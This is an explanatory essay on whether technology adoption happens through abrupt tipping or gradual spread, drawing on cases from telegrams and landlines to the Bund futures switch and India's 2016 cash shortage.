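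Seed crystals have a closer counterpart in clusters of early users. *Ising-like agent-based technology diffusion model* (Laciana and Rovere, 2010) simulated 10,000 people on a square grid, 100 of whom used a new technology at the start. When the technology had a large advantage, a person needed only one neighbor who used it before adopting it, and adoption spread fastest if the early users were scattered. When the advantage was small, a person needed three neighbors who used it. The technology took over in most runs if the early users were close together, but usually did not if they were widely scattered. However, the simulated people all had the same tastes and stayed in fixed places.

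Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind greatly simplify human beings. They argue that the large-scale behavior of many physical systems does not depend on the details of their parts, so a crude model of individuals may still describe a crowd correctly. This has to be checked against data, and they found that physicists had proposed many social models but done little to test them.

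### Phones, births and applause

Michard and Bouchaud (2005), in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, tested the random-field Ising model on three kinds of social change. Their test relies on how the rate of change varies as imitation strengthens but remains too weak to cause a jump.

In the equation above, the slope of m against b peaks at b = 0, where it equals 1/(1 − K). As K approaches 1, the peak gets higher and narrower. Its width shrinks in proportion to (1 − K)^(3/2), so its height is proportional to width^(−2/3). Moving from K = 0.8 to K = 0.9, for example, doubles the height and divides the width by about 2.8. If there were no imitation and places differed only in the variety of people's tastes, the height would instead be proportional to 1/width. To apply this to changes over time, Michard and Bouchaud assumed that the outside condition had changed slowly and smoothly.

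They collected birth rates for 12 European countries from 1950 to 2000 and the number of mobile phones in use in Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Spain from 1994 to 2003. They rescaled each series so that the total change was the same everywhere, calculated the change from one period to the next, and fitted a bell curve to the peak. Phone growth peaked in the first half of 2000 in all five countries, but the height and width of the peak varied considerably. Germany had the sharpest change in both phones and births.

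For applause, Michard and Bouchaud used recordings of 22 performances in one Paris concert studio, with audiences of about 1,000. They removed recordings that were very noisy or otherwise unusual, which left 17. Each listener would have clapped for some length of time if left alone, but could hear how loudly everyone else was still clapping.

| Change | Fitted exponent | Did any case jump? |
|---|---|---|
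| Birth rates | 0.71 ± 0.11 | No |
| Mobile phones | 0.62 ± 0.07 | No |
| End of applause | 0.64 ± 0.07 | Yes, in two recordings |

(The paper's abstract and conclusion swap the exponents for births and phones. The values here come from the sections that describe the fits.)

All three exponents are close to 2/3 and below 1. But the fitted heights and widths had typical errors of about 20 percent, roughly as large as the scatter of the points around the line. The phone result also comes from only five countries. Michard and Bouchaud conceded that the agreement in each individual case was "perhaps not particularly impressive" and gave more weight to the similar results across three different settings. They also tried American crime statistics, but the data were too similar across states for the test to work.

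Because every series has the same total change, an exponent below 1 also indicates that sharper peaks contain a smaller share of that total, and that more of the change happens slowly before or after the peak. Imitation near the critical point would cause this, but so might other processes that combine a fast middle with long, slow tails. The test therefore supports the model but doesn't rule out the alternatives.

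Only applause ended in a jump. In the two abrupt recordings, the clapping stopped in under a second, too quickly to distinguish the stop from the room's echo. Listeners can hear the whole audience at once and stop clapping immediately, whereas phone companies can sell only so many phones a month. Michard and Bouchaud thought all five phone markets were below the critical point, but noted that limited sales capacity would have spread out any jump. A smooth phone adoption curve is therefore little evidence that imitation was too weak to cause a jump.

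### Competing technologies without a breakthrough

A market can switch suddenly between an old and a new technology even if both improve in small steps. Loch and Huberman (1999) modeled this in *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion*. In their model, both technologies have network effects, and people choose between them repeatedly but are uncertain how well each performs. The market has two stable states, one with each technology as the standard, and can shift suddenly from one to the other.

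The shift can come before or after the new technology catches up in performance. Loch and Huberman found that it can come earlier if the new technology improves faster and the market's resistance to switching is low. If resistance is high, it comes later, and a superior technology may never win most of the market. In the worked example with K = 1.5, the new technology still has only 7 percent of users when the two are equally attractive, at b = 0. If b then improves by 0.05 a year, the jump comes about four years later. Forecasters therefore can't date the takeover just by knowing when the new product will match the old one.

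A model can also use thermodynamic terms without containing a phase transition. In *Thermodynamics of Innovation*, Giardini and daCunha (2025) modeled how innovations gain and later lose users, and assigned each innovation a temperature, an entropy and a heat capacity, all calculated from parameters fitted to data. They interpret a high heat capacity, for instance, as an ability to absorb shocks. They also derived an *effective potential*, which is like a landscape where a ball rolls downhill and settles in a valley. A market that can jump between two stable states would need two valleys, but this landscape always has exactly one, so they concluded that their model has no true phase transition.

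Giardini and daCunha fitted the model to Google search interest in Facebook, Snapchat and MySpace, and to the citations of 18 physics papers. The fit for MySpace went wrong just after its peak, around the time that Facebook overtook it in searches. The model includes no rival technology, so it can describe MySpace losing users as the novelty fades but not losing them to Facebook. It also assumes that the rules of adoption stay fixed, while real companies change their strategies. They suggest that transitions may appear in future versions that include competing innovations.

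### Evidence beyond the S-curve

An S-curve of adoption over time cannot show which of these models is right, because causes other than imitation, reinvested profits and differences among adopters can also produce one. Frick and Ishii, in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, obtained an S-curve from people who were unsure how good a product was and knew they could learn more by waiting. Geroski (1999), in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, described models from population ecology in which a technology first gains legitimacy as more firms use it and is then held back by competition.

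A true jump between equilibria can also look like an S-curve. In the market with K = 1.5 and b = 0.1, 10 percent of people use the technology. If a price cut raises b to 0.3, the low equilibrium disappears and the only one left is at 97 percent. If each person reconsiders the choice once a year on average, adoption takes nearly eight years to reach 50 percent and about another three to reach 90 percent. Adoption grows fastest at around 62 percent, so a chart would show an ordinary, slightly lopsided takeover lasting about 11 years. Cabral made the same point about technologies with network effects in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*. Strong network effects make the equilibrium jump, but if people respond to the number of users a short time earlier, the observed path is an S-curve.

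An abrupt change in the data need not involve imitation. The ARPANET dropped NCP overnight because its managers had set a date. People with nearly identical tastes could also switch to a product all at once when its price fell below what it was worth to them, even if nobody cared what anyone else did. They would switch back as soon as the price rose above that value, whereas people in a market with two stable states would keep using the product after the price passed the point at which they had adopted it.

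Researchers can therefore learn more from what happens after a temporary shock. Suppose a subsidy temporarily raises b from 0 to 0.3. With K = 0.5, adoption climbs from 50 percent toward 75 percent and returns to 50 percent after the subsidy ends. With K = 1.5, adoption starts at 7 percent and rises toward 97 percent. If it has passed 50 percent when the subsidy ends, it settles at 93 percent; otherwise it falls back to 7 percent. At the pace in the previous example, reaching 50 percent would take about eight years, so a five-year subsidy would have no lasting effect even though the market had a second stable state. A weaker subsidy that raised b only to 0.15 would also fail, however long it lasted, because adoption would level off at about 12 percent.

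The clearest sign of two stable states would be that small or brief shocks fade while larger or longer ones have permanent effects. Permanence alone is weaker evidence, because people may keep using equipment they have already bought or skills they have already learned. It would be more convincing if new customers kept choosing the technology after subsidized equipment had worn out. After India suddenly withdrew most of its banknotes in 2016, researchers could look for such lasting effects in digital payments. Other researchers look for statistical warning signs before a switch, such as slower recovery from small disturbances.

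Comparing many similar groups can also help. *Adoption Curves and Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2009) models adopters who plan ahead and identifies two patterns that point to social influence. One is a jump in adoption that no outside event explains. The other is a *pattern reversal*, in which a group with more to gain from a technology adopts it later than a group with less to gain. Social influence can exist without producing either pattern, and each counts as evidence only under further assumptions about how people adopt. Brock and Durlauf add that researchers can infer from a market's different outcomes that it has more than one equilibrium only if they observe the same environment repeatedly. A national market usually offers only one history, but researchers can compare many schools or villages. In *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria in Economies with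 Social Interactions*, Bisin, Moro and Topa used data on teenage smoking to estimate a model of this kind. In their estimates, multiple equilibria were common, and which equilibrium students ended up in accounted for about 15 percent of smoking.

Experimenters can deliberately repeat a social change. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* describes an experiment in which a committed minority tried to change what the rest of a group did. In one case, adding a single person to the minority changed the outcome from complete failure to success. A minority of 22 or 23 percent, just below the tipping point, would seem to have hardly more effect than one of 10 percent. That makes it hard to forecast a jump by extending the early figures.

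How much people use a technology gives another clue, and Cabral worked out what each explanation implies for the average use per adopter.

| Why people adopt at different times | Without network effects | With strong network effects |
|---|---|---|
| They differ in how much they would use it | Falls over time | Rises, then falls |
| They hear about it at different times | Stays constant | Rises over time |

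If people differ, the heaviest users adopt first, so each later group lowers average use. Strong network effects initially outweigh this, because every user has more and more people to communicate with. Cabral applied the test to American fax machines from the mid-1960s to 1990. The number of machines rose sharply around 1987, and the number of pages per machine rose and then fell, which fits a market that jumped. But people often shared fax machines, and as prices fell, each machine probably served fewer of them. Pages per person may therefore have kept rising, in which case the figures would fit a market where people with similar needs heard about the fax at different times. Data from after 1990 would not easily settle the matter, because email was beginning to replace the fax by then.

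## Did communication technologies replace one another in steps?

Older communication services in the United States kept growing alongside newer ones for much of the two centuries of data that Odlyzko (2000) assembled in *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*. This differs from the usual history, in which each service replaced the one before, from the letter to the telegraph, the telephone, the mobile phone and internet messaging.

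| Year | Mail (billion pieces a year) | Telegrams (million a year) | Telephone calls (million a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 7.1 | 63 | 7.8 |
| 1910 | 14.9 | 75 | 35.6 |
| 1930 | 27.9 | 212 | 83.5 |
| 1940 | 27.7 | 192 | 98.8 |
| 1950 | 45.1 | 179 | 171 |
| 1960 | 63.7 | 124 | 288 |
| 1970 | 84.9 | 70 | 494 |

Mail also kept growing after 1970. It reached 198 billion pieces in 1998, or 733 per person, compared with fewer than five per person in 1840, just before the telegraph arrived. People had often predicted that the telegraph, the telephone or email would shrink the mail. But its uses changed. By the late 1990s about half of it was advertising, and households sent only about a tenth of first-class letters. The telephone may well have replaced much personal correspondence while businesses supplied most of the mail.

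The number of telegrams sent peaked in 1945, 69 years after the invention of the telephone. Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Telegraph* (2026) dates the fall in the telegraph's share of long-distance communication from about 1920, when calls were getting cheaper and many countries were introducing airmail. The telegraph's share therefore began to fall some 25 years before the number of telegrams did, because the whole market was growing fast enough to make up for the lost share. According to the same wiki's *Western Union*, people went on sending telegrams because many of them had no telephone and because a telegram left a permanent record.

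Applying Fisher and Pry's method to the table would produce a badly wrong forecast, because most telephone calls were local and few local calls replaced a telegram. Americans made about 2.8 billion calls in 1900, or 45 for every telegram, so the telephone already had 98 percent of the combined total. By that measure, it had nearly finished replacing the telegraph 45 years before telegrams peaked. The relevant market was long-distance messages, where the telegraph was still the main fast service in 1900.

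The date of the telegraph's decline also depends on whether telex counts as telegraphy. Businesses increasingly used telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages directly from one office to another. Odlyzko notes that if the figures had included it, the steep fall would have appeared in the 1980s instead of the 1950s and 1960s. The fax, which ran over ordinary telephone lines, then replaced what remained of the telegraph and telex.

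### How the telegram and the letter declined

The average American telegram brought in about 70 cents in 1930 and $5.77 in 1970, without adjusting for inflation. Odlyzko describes a "vicious spiral" behind the rise. Most of a telegraph company's costs were fixed, so when traffic fell, each remaining message had to cover more of them. The company raised its prices, which drove away more customers. Traffic fell gradually, by about 3.6 percent a year in the 1950s and 5.6 percent in the 1960s, though such a spiral could in principle cause a sudden collapse.

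Western Union, the main American telegraph company, did not formally end its telegram service until 27 January 2006, according to the company notice quoted in Live Science's *Era Ends*. The closure was abrupt, but almost everyone had stopped sending telegrams by then. An Associated Press report quoted by Poynter (2015) put the previous year's traffic at 20,000 messages, at about $10 each. That is roughly one ten-thousandth of the traffic in 1930.

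India followed the same course about 40 years later. Its telegraph service peaked in 1985, with 60 million telegrams a year and 45,000 offices. Only 75 offices remained when the state company closed the service in July 2013, according to *India ends the telegram, but internet access is not close behind* (Reilly, 2013). Only 13 percent of Indians then used the internet, while 56 percent had a mobile phone. Of the phone owners, 42 percent sent text messages and 9 percent went online with their phones. For most Indians, calls and texts therefore replaced the telegram, and the internet came later.

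Another company can continue a service after its main operator closes it. The Christian Science Monitor's *India bids farewell to state run telegram service after 163 years. Stop* reports that a private Canadian company began sending telegrams in the United States after Western Union stopped, and then did the same in India. A service can also outlast its technology. Sizzltek's *Worldwide use of telegrams by country* gives the end of 2022 as the closing date in Germany, but the German post office had been delivering its telegrams the next day as ordinary mail.

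Mail also declined, but much later. The US Postal Service carried about half as much mail in 2024 as in 2006, according to CNN figures that Public TV relayed. A forecaster in 1998 could have cited a century and a half of evidence that new technologies do not reduce mail volume, but would have been wrong within a decade.

The decline of letters went furthest in Denmark, where the post office carried nearly 1.5 billion a year at its peak, according to Semafor's *Danish postal service stops delivering letters after 400 years* (2025). The Universal Postal Union's article *Denmark's postal reform* gives volumes of 196 million in 2020, 147 million in 2023 and about 90 million in 2025. The average annual decline therefore rose from about 9 percent in 2020–2023 to about 22 percent in 2023–2025. An estimated 95 percent of Danes already used digital mail by 2023, so its spread is unlikely to fully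 explain the faster decline. Letter prices also rose, and a new postal law took effect in January 2024.

The law no longer required the state to appoint one company to provide a full letter service. PostNord, the national operator, delivered its last letter on 30 December 2025 and kept only its parcel business. A competitor, DAO, still delivers letters throughout the country, although a Danish official told the UPU that some people thought letters had ended altogether. DAO also delivers newspapers, magazines and parcels, so it can spread the cost of its rounds and is less vulnerable to the spiral that ruined the telegraph. Denmark's letter service therefore lost users gradually and changed carrier abruptly, but it has not yet ended.

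### Landlines and the British switch-off

Mobile phones did not at first displace landlines. The United States had 200,000 mobile subscribers in 1985 and 76 million in 1999, and Odlyzko found that wired telephony was still growing. According to the International Telecommunication Union, mobile subscriptions overtook fixed lines worldwide in 2002. The number of fixed lines kept growing until about 2006, when it reached roughly 1.26 billion, and fell below a billion in the following decade.

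One reason for the slow change is that a mobile phone can call a landline, so people could switch without waiting for their friends or losing touch with them. In the previous section's model, connections between the networks keep K low, so the market can move without a jump. This fits the mobile-phone data from five European countries, none of which showed a jump.

Britain has set a date to close its analogue telephone network. BT, the former state monopoly, originally planned to close it by the end of 2025. Computer Weekly's *Openreach puts a stop to copper for another million UK premises* reports that in May 2024 BT moved the date to January 2027, partly to protect people who rely on telecare alarms to call for help. BT's subsidiary Openreach, which runs the lines, has published how many still have to move.

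| Date | Lines left on the old service |
|---|---|
| Start of the programme | Over 16 million |
| February 2026 | 2.8 million |
| April 2026 | 2.5 million |
| June 2026 | 1.9 million |
| July 2026 | 1.5 million |
| 30 October 2026 | 1.1 million |

The last figure is the sum of the regional totals in Jackson's *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines* (2026), which also reports that BT will not postpone the closure again. From July to October, the number of lines fell by a little over 100,000 a month. At that pace, about 700,000 would remain on 31 January 2027. In June, ISPreview's *Openreach Says No BIG BANG in Jan 2027* (2026) suggested that the remainder would probably be in the high tens of thousands. To reach that level, the phone companies would have to move more than 300,000 lines a month, about as many as they managed between April and June. The remaining lines are also harder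 to move, because many serve lift telephones, fire alarms and payment terminals, and some large organizations have no record of what their lines are connected to.

These figures are a poor basis for an S-curve because Openreach is pushing customers off the old service. Openreach's *Time for a "big switch-up" as PSTN switch-off looms* (2026) announced price rises in April, July and October that together doubled the wholesale rent on the old lines. Openreach also has trouble finding spare parts and people who know the equipment. One of its managers told an interviewer that the country was at "the tipping point", where staying on the old network was more worrying than leaving it. The tipping point she described results from worn-out equipment and has little to do with users imitating one another.

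Even at the deadline, not everyone will lose service at once. Openreach plans to move remaining customers to a basic emergency service and charge phone companies £35 a month before tax for it, according to *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off* (Jackson, 2026). Broadband on those lines will continue where that is technically possible. Customers with ISDN, an older digital service, have no fallback and will lose it on 1 February. Lines that rival companies run from their own equipment in Openreach's exchanges can continue because they fall outside the programme.

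### Was the internet the telephone network in a new state?

Gruen wrote on Club Troppo that the telephone network had changed phase and become the internet. He was largely right about the hardware. Odlyzko's *Implications for the Long Distance Network* explains that data networks grew quickly mainly because they could use what telephone companies had already built. Telegraph companies, by contrast, had to build their own lines.

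The British switch-off also reuses existing wire. Many customers will unplug their telephone from the wall and plug it into a broadband router, and their calls will then travel as data, in many cases over the same copper wire. The wire will therefore remain in use after the telephone network it was made for has closed, much as water molecules remain when ice melts. Openreach expects to close most of its old exchanges after 2030, and Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk* (2026) reports that Brussels wants EU countries to retire their copper networks by 2035.

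The internet and the analogue telephone network have run side by side for decades, often over the same copper lines. The ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983, and Britain's analogue telephone network is due to close in 2027. The internet no longer depends on copper lines. Openreach expected to stop selling copper products by February 2026 in exchange areas with about 12.5 million premises, because most premises there could get fibre.

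The biggest change was in how networks used their lines. A traditional telephone call reserved a channel end to end until someone hung up, even when nobody was speaking. Packet switching divides data into small addressed blocks, which share the lines with other users' blocks. An idle user takes up almost no capacity, and the same network can carry speech, text or video. The network's owner no longer has to build each new service into the exchanges. This supports Gruen's claim that anyone with a good product can put it online. His description of nodes helping one another is less accurate, since most of the machines that forward packets belong to companies that charge for the service.

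Gruen also thought that the new network had eliminated complicated prices and large markups. The evidence for this is weaker, because Odlyzko found that prices had tended to fall and become simpler on older networks too. In the late 1850s, Britain's two main telegraph companies charged according to distance. A new competitor then charged one shilling for any telegram of up to 20 words, regardless of distance, and they had to match its price. In 1865 the three companies agreed to return to charging by distance. The government nationalized the telegraph in 1870 and introduced a uniform rate, which lasted for more than a century. The price structure changed with competition, collusion and public ownership, while the technology stayed much the same.

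American telephone companies offered most households unlimited local calls for a flat monthly fee throughout the 20th century. By 2000 the most popular long-distance plans charged the same at any distance and any time of day. The online services CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL at first charged by the minute and for individual emails, until complaints and competition forced them to adopt flat fees in the mid-1990s. Odlyzko concluded that people strongly prefer simple prices, and that companies end up offering them once a service becomes cheap and people use it often.

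Gruen's view still has some merit. The cost of running the internet depends very little on traffic until the lines become congested, which makes a flat fee easier to sustain. Early telephone exchanges cost more to run as calls increased, because an operator had to connect every call and larger exchanges needed more operators per call. But automatic switching had removed much of that cost before most people had heard of the internet.

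### Forecasts of how far a service would spread

Telephone companies repeatedly underestimated how widely telephones would spread. Theodore Vail, who ran the early Bell company, expected at most one telephone for every 100 people. In 1905, Bell estimated the limit at 20 per 100 and admitted that even this might seem "beyond reason". The head of the Swedish telephone company said in 1976 that his industry's assumed saturation levels had "constantly proved to be too low". The worst error Odlyzko records was by the consulting firm McKinsey, which predicted in the mid-1980s that Americans would have fewer than a million mobile phones in 2000, but the total passed a million in 1988.

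More data would not necessarily have solved the problem. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the number of users rises, and reaches zero at the ceiling. American mobile subscriptions grew at a continuous rate of 38 percent in 1990–91, when there were about 5 million, and 23 percent in 1998–99, when there were about 69 million. A line through those two points gives a ceiling of about 160 million, but there were more than 300 million subscriptions by 2011. The growth rate had also been 38 percent in 1994–95, an early sign that the line did not fit.

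Forecasts of internet traffic, by contrast, were too high. Some reports in the late 1990s gave growth rates of 1,000 percent a year, which is elevenfold growth. *The size and growth rate of the internet* traces one such figure to data that stopped at the end of 1996, just after a short burst of abnormally fast growth. By the time the figure circulated, traffic was roughly doubling each year. That was still extraordinary for a communications network, but a company that built for elevenfold growth would have had over five times the capacity it needed after one year and about 30 times after two.

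### The forecast that Facebook would collapse

Unlike telephone networks, social networks did not connect to one another, so a MySpace member could not use MySpace to write to a friend on Facebook. A user whose friends had moved therefore had a good reason to follow them. MySpace peaked in 2008, with 75.9 million unique monthly visits in the United States, and had faded into obscurity by 2011. News Corp bought it for $580 million in 2005 and later sold it for $35 million.

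Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, compared joining a social network to catching a disease. Their model divides a fixed population N into people who might join (S), current users (I, for infected) and people who have left or refuse to join (R, for recovered). People change groups at these rates:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − νIR/N

dR/dt = νIR/N

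Here β measures how readily users recruit others, and ν measures how readily people who have left persuade users to leave. In the standard disease model, patients recover at a steady rate without anyone's help. Cannarella and Spechler thought this was wrong for a social network, where people tend to lose interest when their friends do. When fitted to Google searches for "MySpace", their version had a squared error about 75 percent smaller than the standard model's.

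The equations contain two S-curves. While hardly anyone has left, R is close to zero and the number of users follows a logistic curve with steepness β. Once nearly everyone has joined, S is close to zero and the number who have left follows another logistic curve:

dR/dt = νR(1 − R/N)

The decline is thus a Fisher–Pry substitution in which not using Facebook replaces using it, with a ceiling of 100 percent. If R starts with even one person, it keeps growing until there are no users left. The equations therefore made Facebook's decline inevitable, and the model could forecast only its timing.

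Cannarella and Spechler fitted the model to searches for "Facebook" from January 2004 to the start of 2014. In the best fit, the network would shrink to 20 percent of its maximum size around the end of 2014. When they allowed the squared error to rise by up to 15 percent, that date ranged from July 2014 to February 2016. Their conclusion stated the forecast more loosely, saying that Facebook would lose 80 percent of its peak users between 2015 and 2017.

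Facebook's data scientists replied with a parody the same month. Using similar reasoning, they forecast from falling Google searches and other trends that Princeton University, where Cannarella and Spechler were based, would lose half its students by 2018 and have none by 2021. Contrary to Cannarella and Spechler's forecast, Facebook grew from 1.23 billion monthly users at the end of 2013 to 2.13 billion at the end of 2017.

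Searches for Facebook were a doubtful measure of how many people used it, because someone who opens it from an app or a bookmark does not search for its name. Searches can therefore fall while use rises. Cannarella and Spechler argued that searches measured activity better than registered accounts, which include abandoned ones. They also attributed a sudden 20 percent jump in searches in October 2012 to a change at Google, and multiplied all later figures by 0.804 to remove it. This adjustment lowered the data from which they estimated the decline.

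The figures from after 2012 covered only a short period, but Cannarella and Spechler acknowledged that everything about the decline depended on them. Without them, the model could fit a Facebook that stayed the same size indefinitely. The data could establish little, because the early and late forecasts fitted almost equally well despite very different starting values. In the early forecast, people who had left or would never join made up about one in a billion of the population at the start. In the late forecast, they made up about four in ten thousand, roughly 400,000 times as many. The range of dates also covered only the uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that the model was wrong.

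Cannarella and Spechler could not test that possibility with MySpace, because it was a single network they had chosen after it rose and fell. Their model, like Giardini and daCunha's, leaves out rivals, so its fit could not show whether MySpace's users had tired of social networks or moved to Facebook.

In *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks*, Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam (2016) proved that a network in the original infectious-recovery model always loses all its users eventually. They extended the model so that any proportion of the population could remain users in the long run, without changing the early exponential growth. A forecaster therefore couldn't tell from a network's early growth alone whether it would last or disappear.

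## When have payments and financial markets switched abruptly, and when have they not?

Between the summers of 1997 and 1998, trading in Europe's most popular bond contract moved from London to Frankfurt. The contract was a future on the Bund, the German government's ten-year bond. A future commits its buyer and seller to trade on a set later date at a price agreed now. At LIFFE, the London futures exchange, traders called out bids and offers on a trading floor, a method known as open outcry. Traders at the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt used screens. The two exchanges' contracts were essentially identical, so the move shows that a market can switch abruptly from one trading system to another without a change in the product.

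### How London lost the Bund

LIFFE launched its Bund contract in 1988, and DTB followed in November 1990. *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007) traced the contest up to 1998. The table combines that paper's market-share figures with monthly figures from three 1998 newspaper reports: Paterson's *Liffe cuts fees as battle with Frankfurt escalates*, Verity's *Liffe still losing ground to rival* and Callaway's *Battle of the bourses*.

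| Date | DTB (screens) | LIFFE (floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 1991 | Almost 20% | Just over 80% |
| 1992–96 | About 30% | About 70% |
| End of 1997 | About 50% | About 50% |
| February 1998 | 61% | 39% |
| March 1998 | About 70% | About 30% |
| April 1998 | 81% | 19% |
| June 1998 | About 90% | About 10% |

Fisher and Pry's method would have failed here. A line through DTB's share of 20 percent in July 1991 and 30 percent in mid-1996 puts the halfway point in 2004, more than six years late. A line through the flat years from 1992 to 1996 never reaches halfway. Once the market tipped, the ratio of DTB's share to LIFFE's rose fast enough between February and June 1998 to imply a takeover time of about ten months. LIFFE's volume also fell in absolute terms, from 3.23 million Bund contracts in March 1998 to 1.56 million in April.

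Traders prefer a *liquid* market, where they can buy or sell large amounts without moving the price much. A market becomes more liquid as more people trade in it, and this strong network effect protected LIFFE at first. DTB's first days were disappointing, and it gained its early share only after leading German banks agreed in 1991 to stand ready to buy and sell there. Its share then stayed at about 30 percent for five years, even though its transaction fees were lower than LIFFE's for most of the decade.

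Several things changed shortly before the market tipped. At first, only firms with an office in Germany could trade on DTB. A European directive opened it to firms throughout the EU in January 1996, and American regulators let US traders use it the next month. DTB extended its trading hours to match LIFFE's in August 1997, and in September both exchanges waived their fees on the Bund. By then a sixth of DTB's members were in London. Bund trading also grew more than tenfold during the 1990s, which may have made LIFFE's extra liquidity less important.

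In 2007, Cantillon and Yin attributed the switch to DTB mainly to easier access combined with electronic trading, because most of DTB's new members had never belonged to LIFFE. *Competition between Exchanges* (Cantillon and Yin, 2010), a later draft that replaced that paper, found that deregulation had only a marginal effect on membership. It gave more weight to differences in what the exchanges offered besides the Bund, and to a changing population of traders that increasingly favored DTB. Neither version found that German banks' national loyalty had decided the outcome, although some people in the industry believed it had.

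Individual firms' trading volumes were not available, so both papers explain why firms joined an exchange, but membership changed much more smoothly than trading. Between November 1990 and March 1999, LIFFE had between 141 and 156 members entitled to trade interest-rate products, while DTB's membership ranged from 62 to 309. Cantillon and Yin noted that the trading figures contain a sudden break but the membership figures do not. Firms could belong to both exchanges or trade through a broker, so they could prepare to move without giving up trading in London. The 2010 draft estimates that dual membership delayed the tipping by a few years, because it helped LIFFE keep members more than it helped DTB gain them.

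LIFFE could not reverse the switch. It cut its charge on financial futures from 42p to 25p per contract on 1 April 1998, but its share of Bund trading fell by 11 percentage points that month. In August it moved its Bund trading entirely onto screens, which removed the main technical difference from DTB, but the trading did not return. A new contract it launched late that year to challenge the Bund never attracted much trading. This is good evidence of hysteresis, though LIFFE never fully restored the conditions of 1996.

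The evidence that screens were simply better is weaker. Breedon and Holland (1998), in *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, found that the two exchanges had similar variable trading costs and contributed about equally to setting the price. In the spring of 1998, LIFFE still dominated contracts on short-term interest rates, which it traded by open outcry, and their volume was up 58 percent for the year to date. Traders had moved one contract to another exchange, but screens took longer to replace trading floors more widely, and LIFFE became fully electronic only after it had lost the Bund.

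### India's cash shortage

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that the country's 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86.4 percent of the value of currency in circulation. People had until 30 December to deposit them at a bank, but could withdraw replacements only in limited amounts. To keep the plan secret, the central bank had printed too few new notes in advance. Currency in circulation fell by almost half in November, but the supply was back to normal by February 2017.

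*Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) uses this temporary shock to test whether network effects can make a change last. Its data cover about a million merchants who used India's largest mobile wallet, an app that let customers pay from their phones. Merchants needed only a phone and a bank account to join, and small merchants paid no fees. The number of payments rose by more than 150 percent in the first week. Apart from a small dip in early February, use did not fall when cash returned.

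National totals could not establish the cause, because the government was promoting electronic payments at the same time. Crouzet and colleagues therefore compared districts. Certain bank branches, called currency chests, receive new notes from the central bank and distribute them locally. Where banks with a chest held a small share of deposits, people had more trouble getting new notes. The researchers defined a district's exposure to the shortage as

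exposure = 1 − (share of the district's deposits held by banks with a currency chest there)

They checked the measure against bank deposits, which should rise most where people had handed in old notes and could not withdraw new ones. Deposits did grow faster in more exposed districts in the last quarter of 2016, but the relationship was weak or absent in other quarters. They then estimated

log(use) = district effect + month effect + δ × (exposure × after) + controls

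where "after" is 1 from November 2016 and 0 before. The district effect removes permanent differences between places, and the month effect removes anything that affected the whole country equally. The controls allow for districts with different populations, bank deposits and access to banks to follow different paths. The coefficient δ therefore measures how much more wallet use grew where the cash shortage was worse.

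In districts whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, the value of wallet payments grew about 55 percent more and the number of merchants using the wallet grew 20 percent more. Most of the effect came from the two most exposed fifths of districts, as one would expect if small shocks had little effect. Household spending fell temporarily in the exposed districts, so a local shopping boom cannot explain the result.

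New merchants continued to join the wallet faster in the exposed districts through the spring of 2017, after cash had become available again. This is stronger evidence of a network effect than continued use by existing merchants, which could have been habit. Few merchants had expensive equipment that would have locked them in. Each additional 50 kilometers between a district and a city where the wallet was already popular reduced the increase in payments by about 19 percent, even after the researchers allowed for distance to the state capital.

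Crouzet and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns. If the profit from taking cash is normally 1, the profit from taking the wallet is

0.974 + 0.062X

where X is the share of retailers who use it. The wallet is thus 2.6 percent less profitable than cash if nobody else uses it and 3.6 percent more profitable if everyone does. The two are equally profitable when about 42 percent of retailers use the wallet. Retailers in the model also look ahead, so their decisions depend on how long they expect the shortage to last. The model gives these increases in the average share of retailers using the wallet by May 2017:

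| Scenario | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Shortage as it happened | 6.5 |
| No network effect | About 3.5, and already declining |
| Shock half as large | About 4.5 |
| Shock fades in one month instead of three | About 1 |

The first two rows are the basis for the paper's estimate that network effects account for about 45 percent of the increase. The estimate would be about 25 percent if the shock had changed merchants' view of cash for about eight months instead of three.

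The result supports hysteresis, because a temporary shortage of cash lastingly increased the use of wallets, but it does not show that India flipped from one stable state to another. The average increase of 6.5 points is far below the 42 percent at which the wallet matches cash in normal times. Withdrawals from cash machines also returned to their earlier level, as did the amount of cash relative to people's other liquid savings.

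Districts also differ in ways unrelated to the shortage. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion* that older Indian consumers were less inclined to use new payment methods, so businesses with younger customers had more reason to accept them.

### A payment app that spread gradually

Costa Rica's central bank launched SINPE Móvil in May 2015 to let people send each other money by phone. By 2021, more than 60 percent of adults used it, and its payments were worth about a tenth of the country's GDP. Araujo reports that over 80 percent of people older than 15 were active users in 2025, with more than 65 million payments a month.

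Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, explained how an app with strong network effects could spread without a jump. In their model, a person who has adopted the app receives a benefit at each moment of

x(θ₀ + θₙN)

where N is the share of people who have adopted it and x is how useful that person finds it. The constant θ₀ sets the benefit that does not depend on other users, and θₙ measures the strength of the network effect. Adopting the app has a one-off cost, so people have a reason to wait until more of their contacts have it or until they need it more themselves.

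The model by Alvarez and colleagues can have three steady states: one where nobody uses the app, one where many people do, and an unstable one between them with low adoption. A small disturbance can move the market from the unstable state toward either of the others. If too few people start with the app, there is an equilibrium in which nobody else ever joins. Adoption can still rise smoothly despite this critical mass, because the path to high adoption is gradual when each person's need for the app varies over time. In a version of the model where need differed between people but never changed for any one person, adoption jumped.

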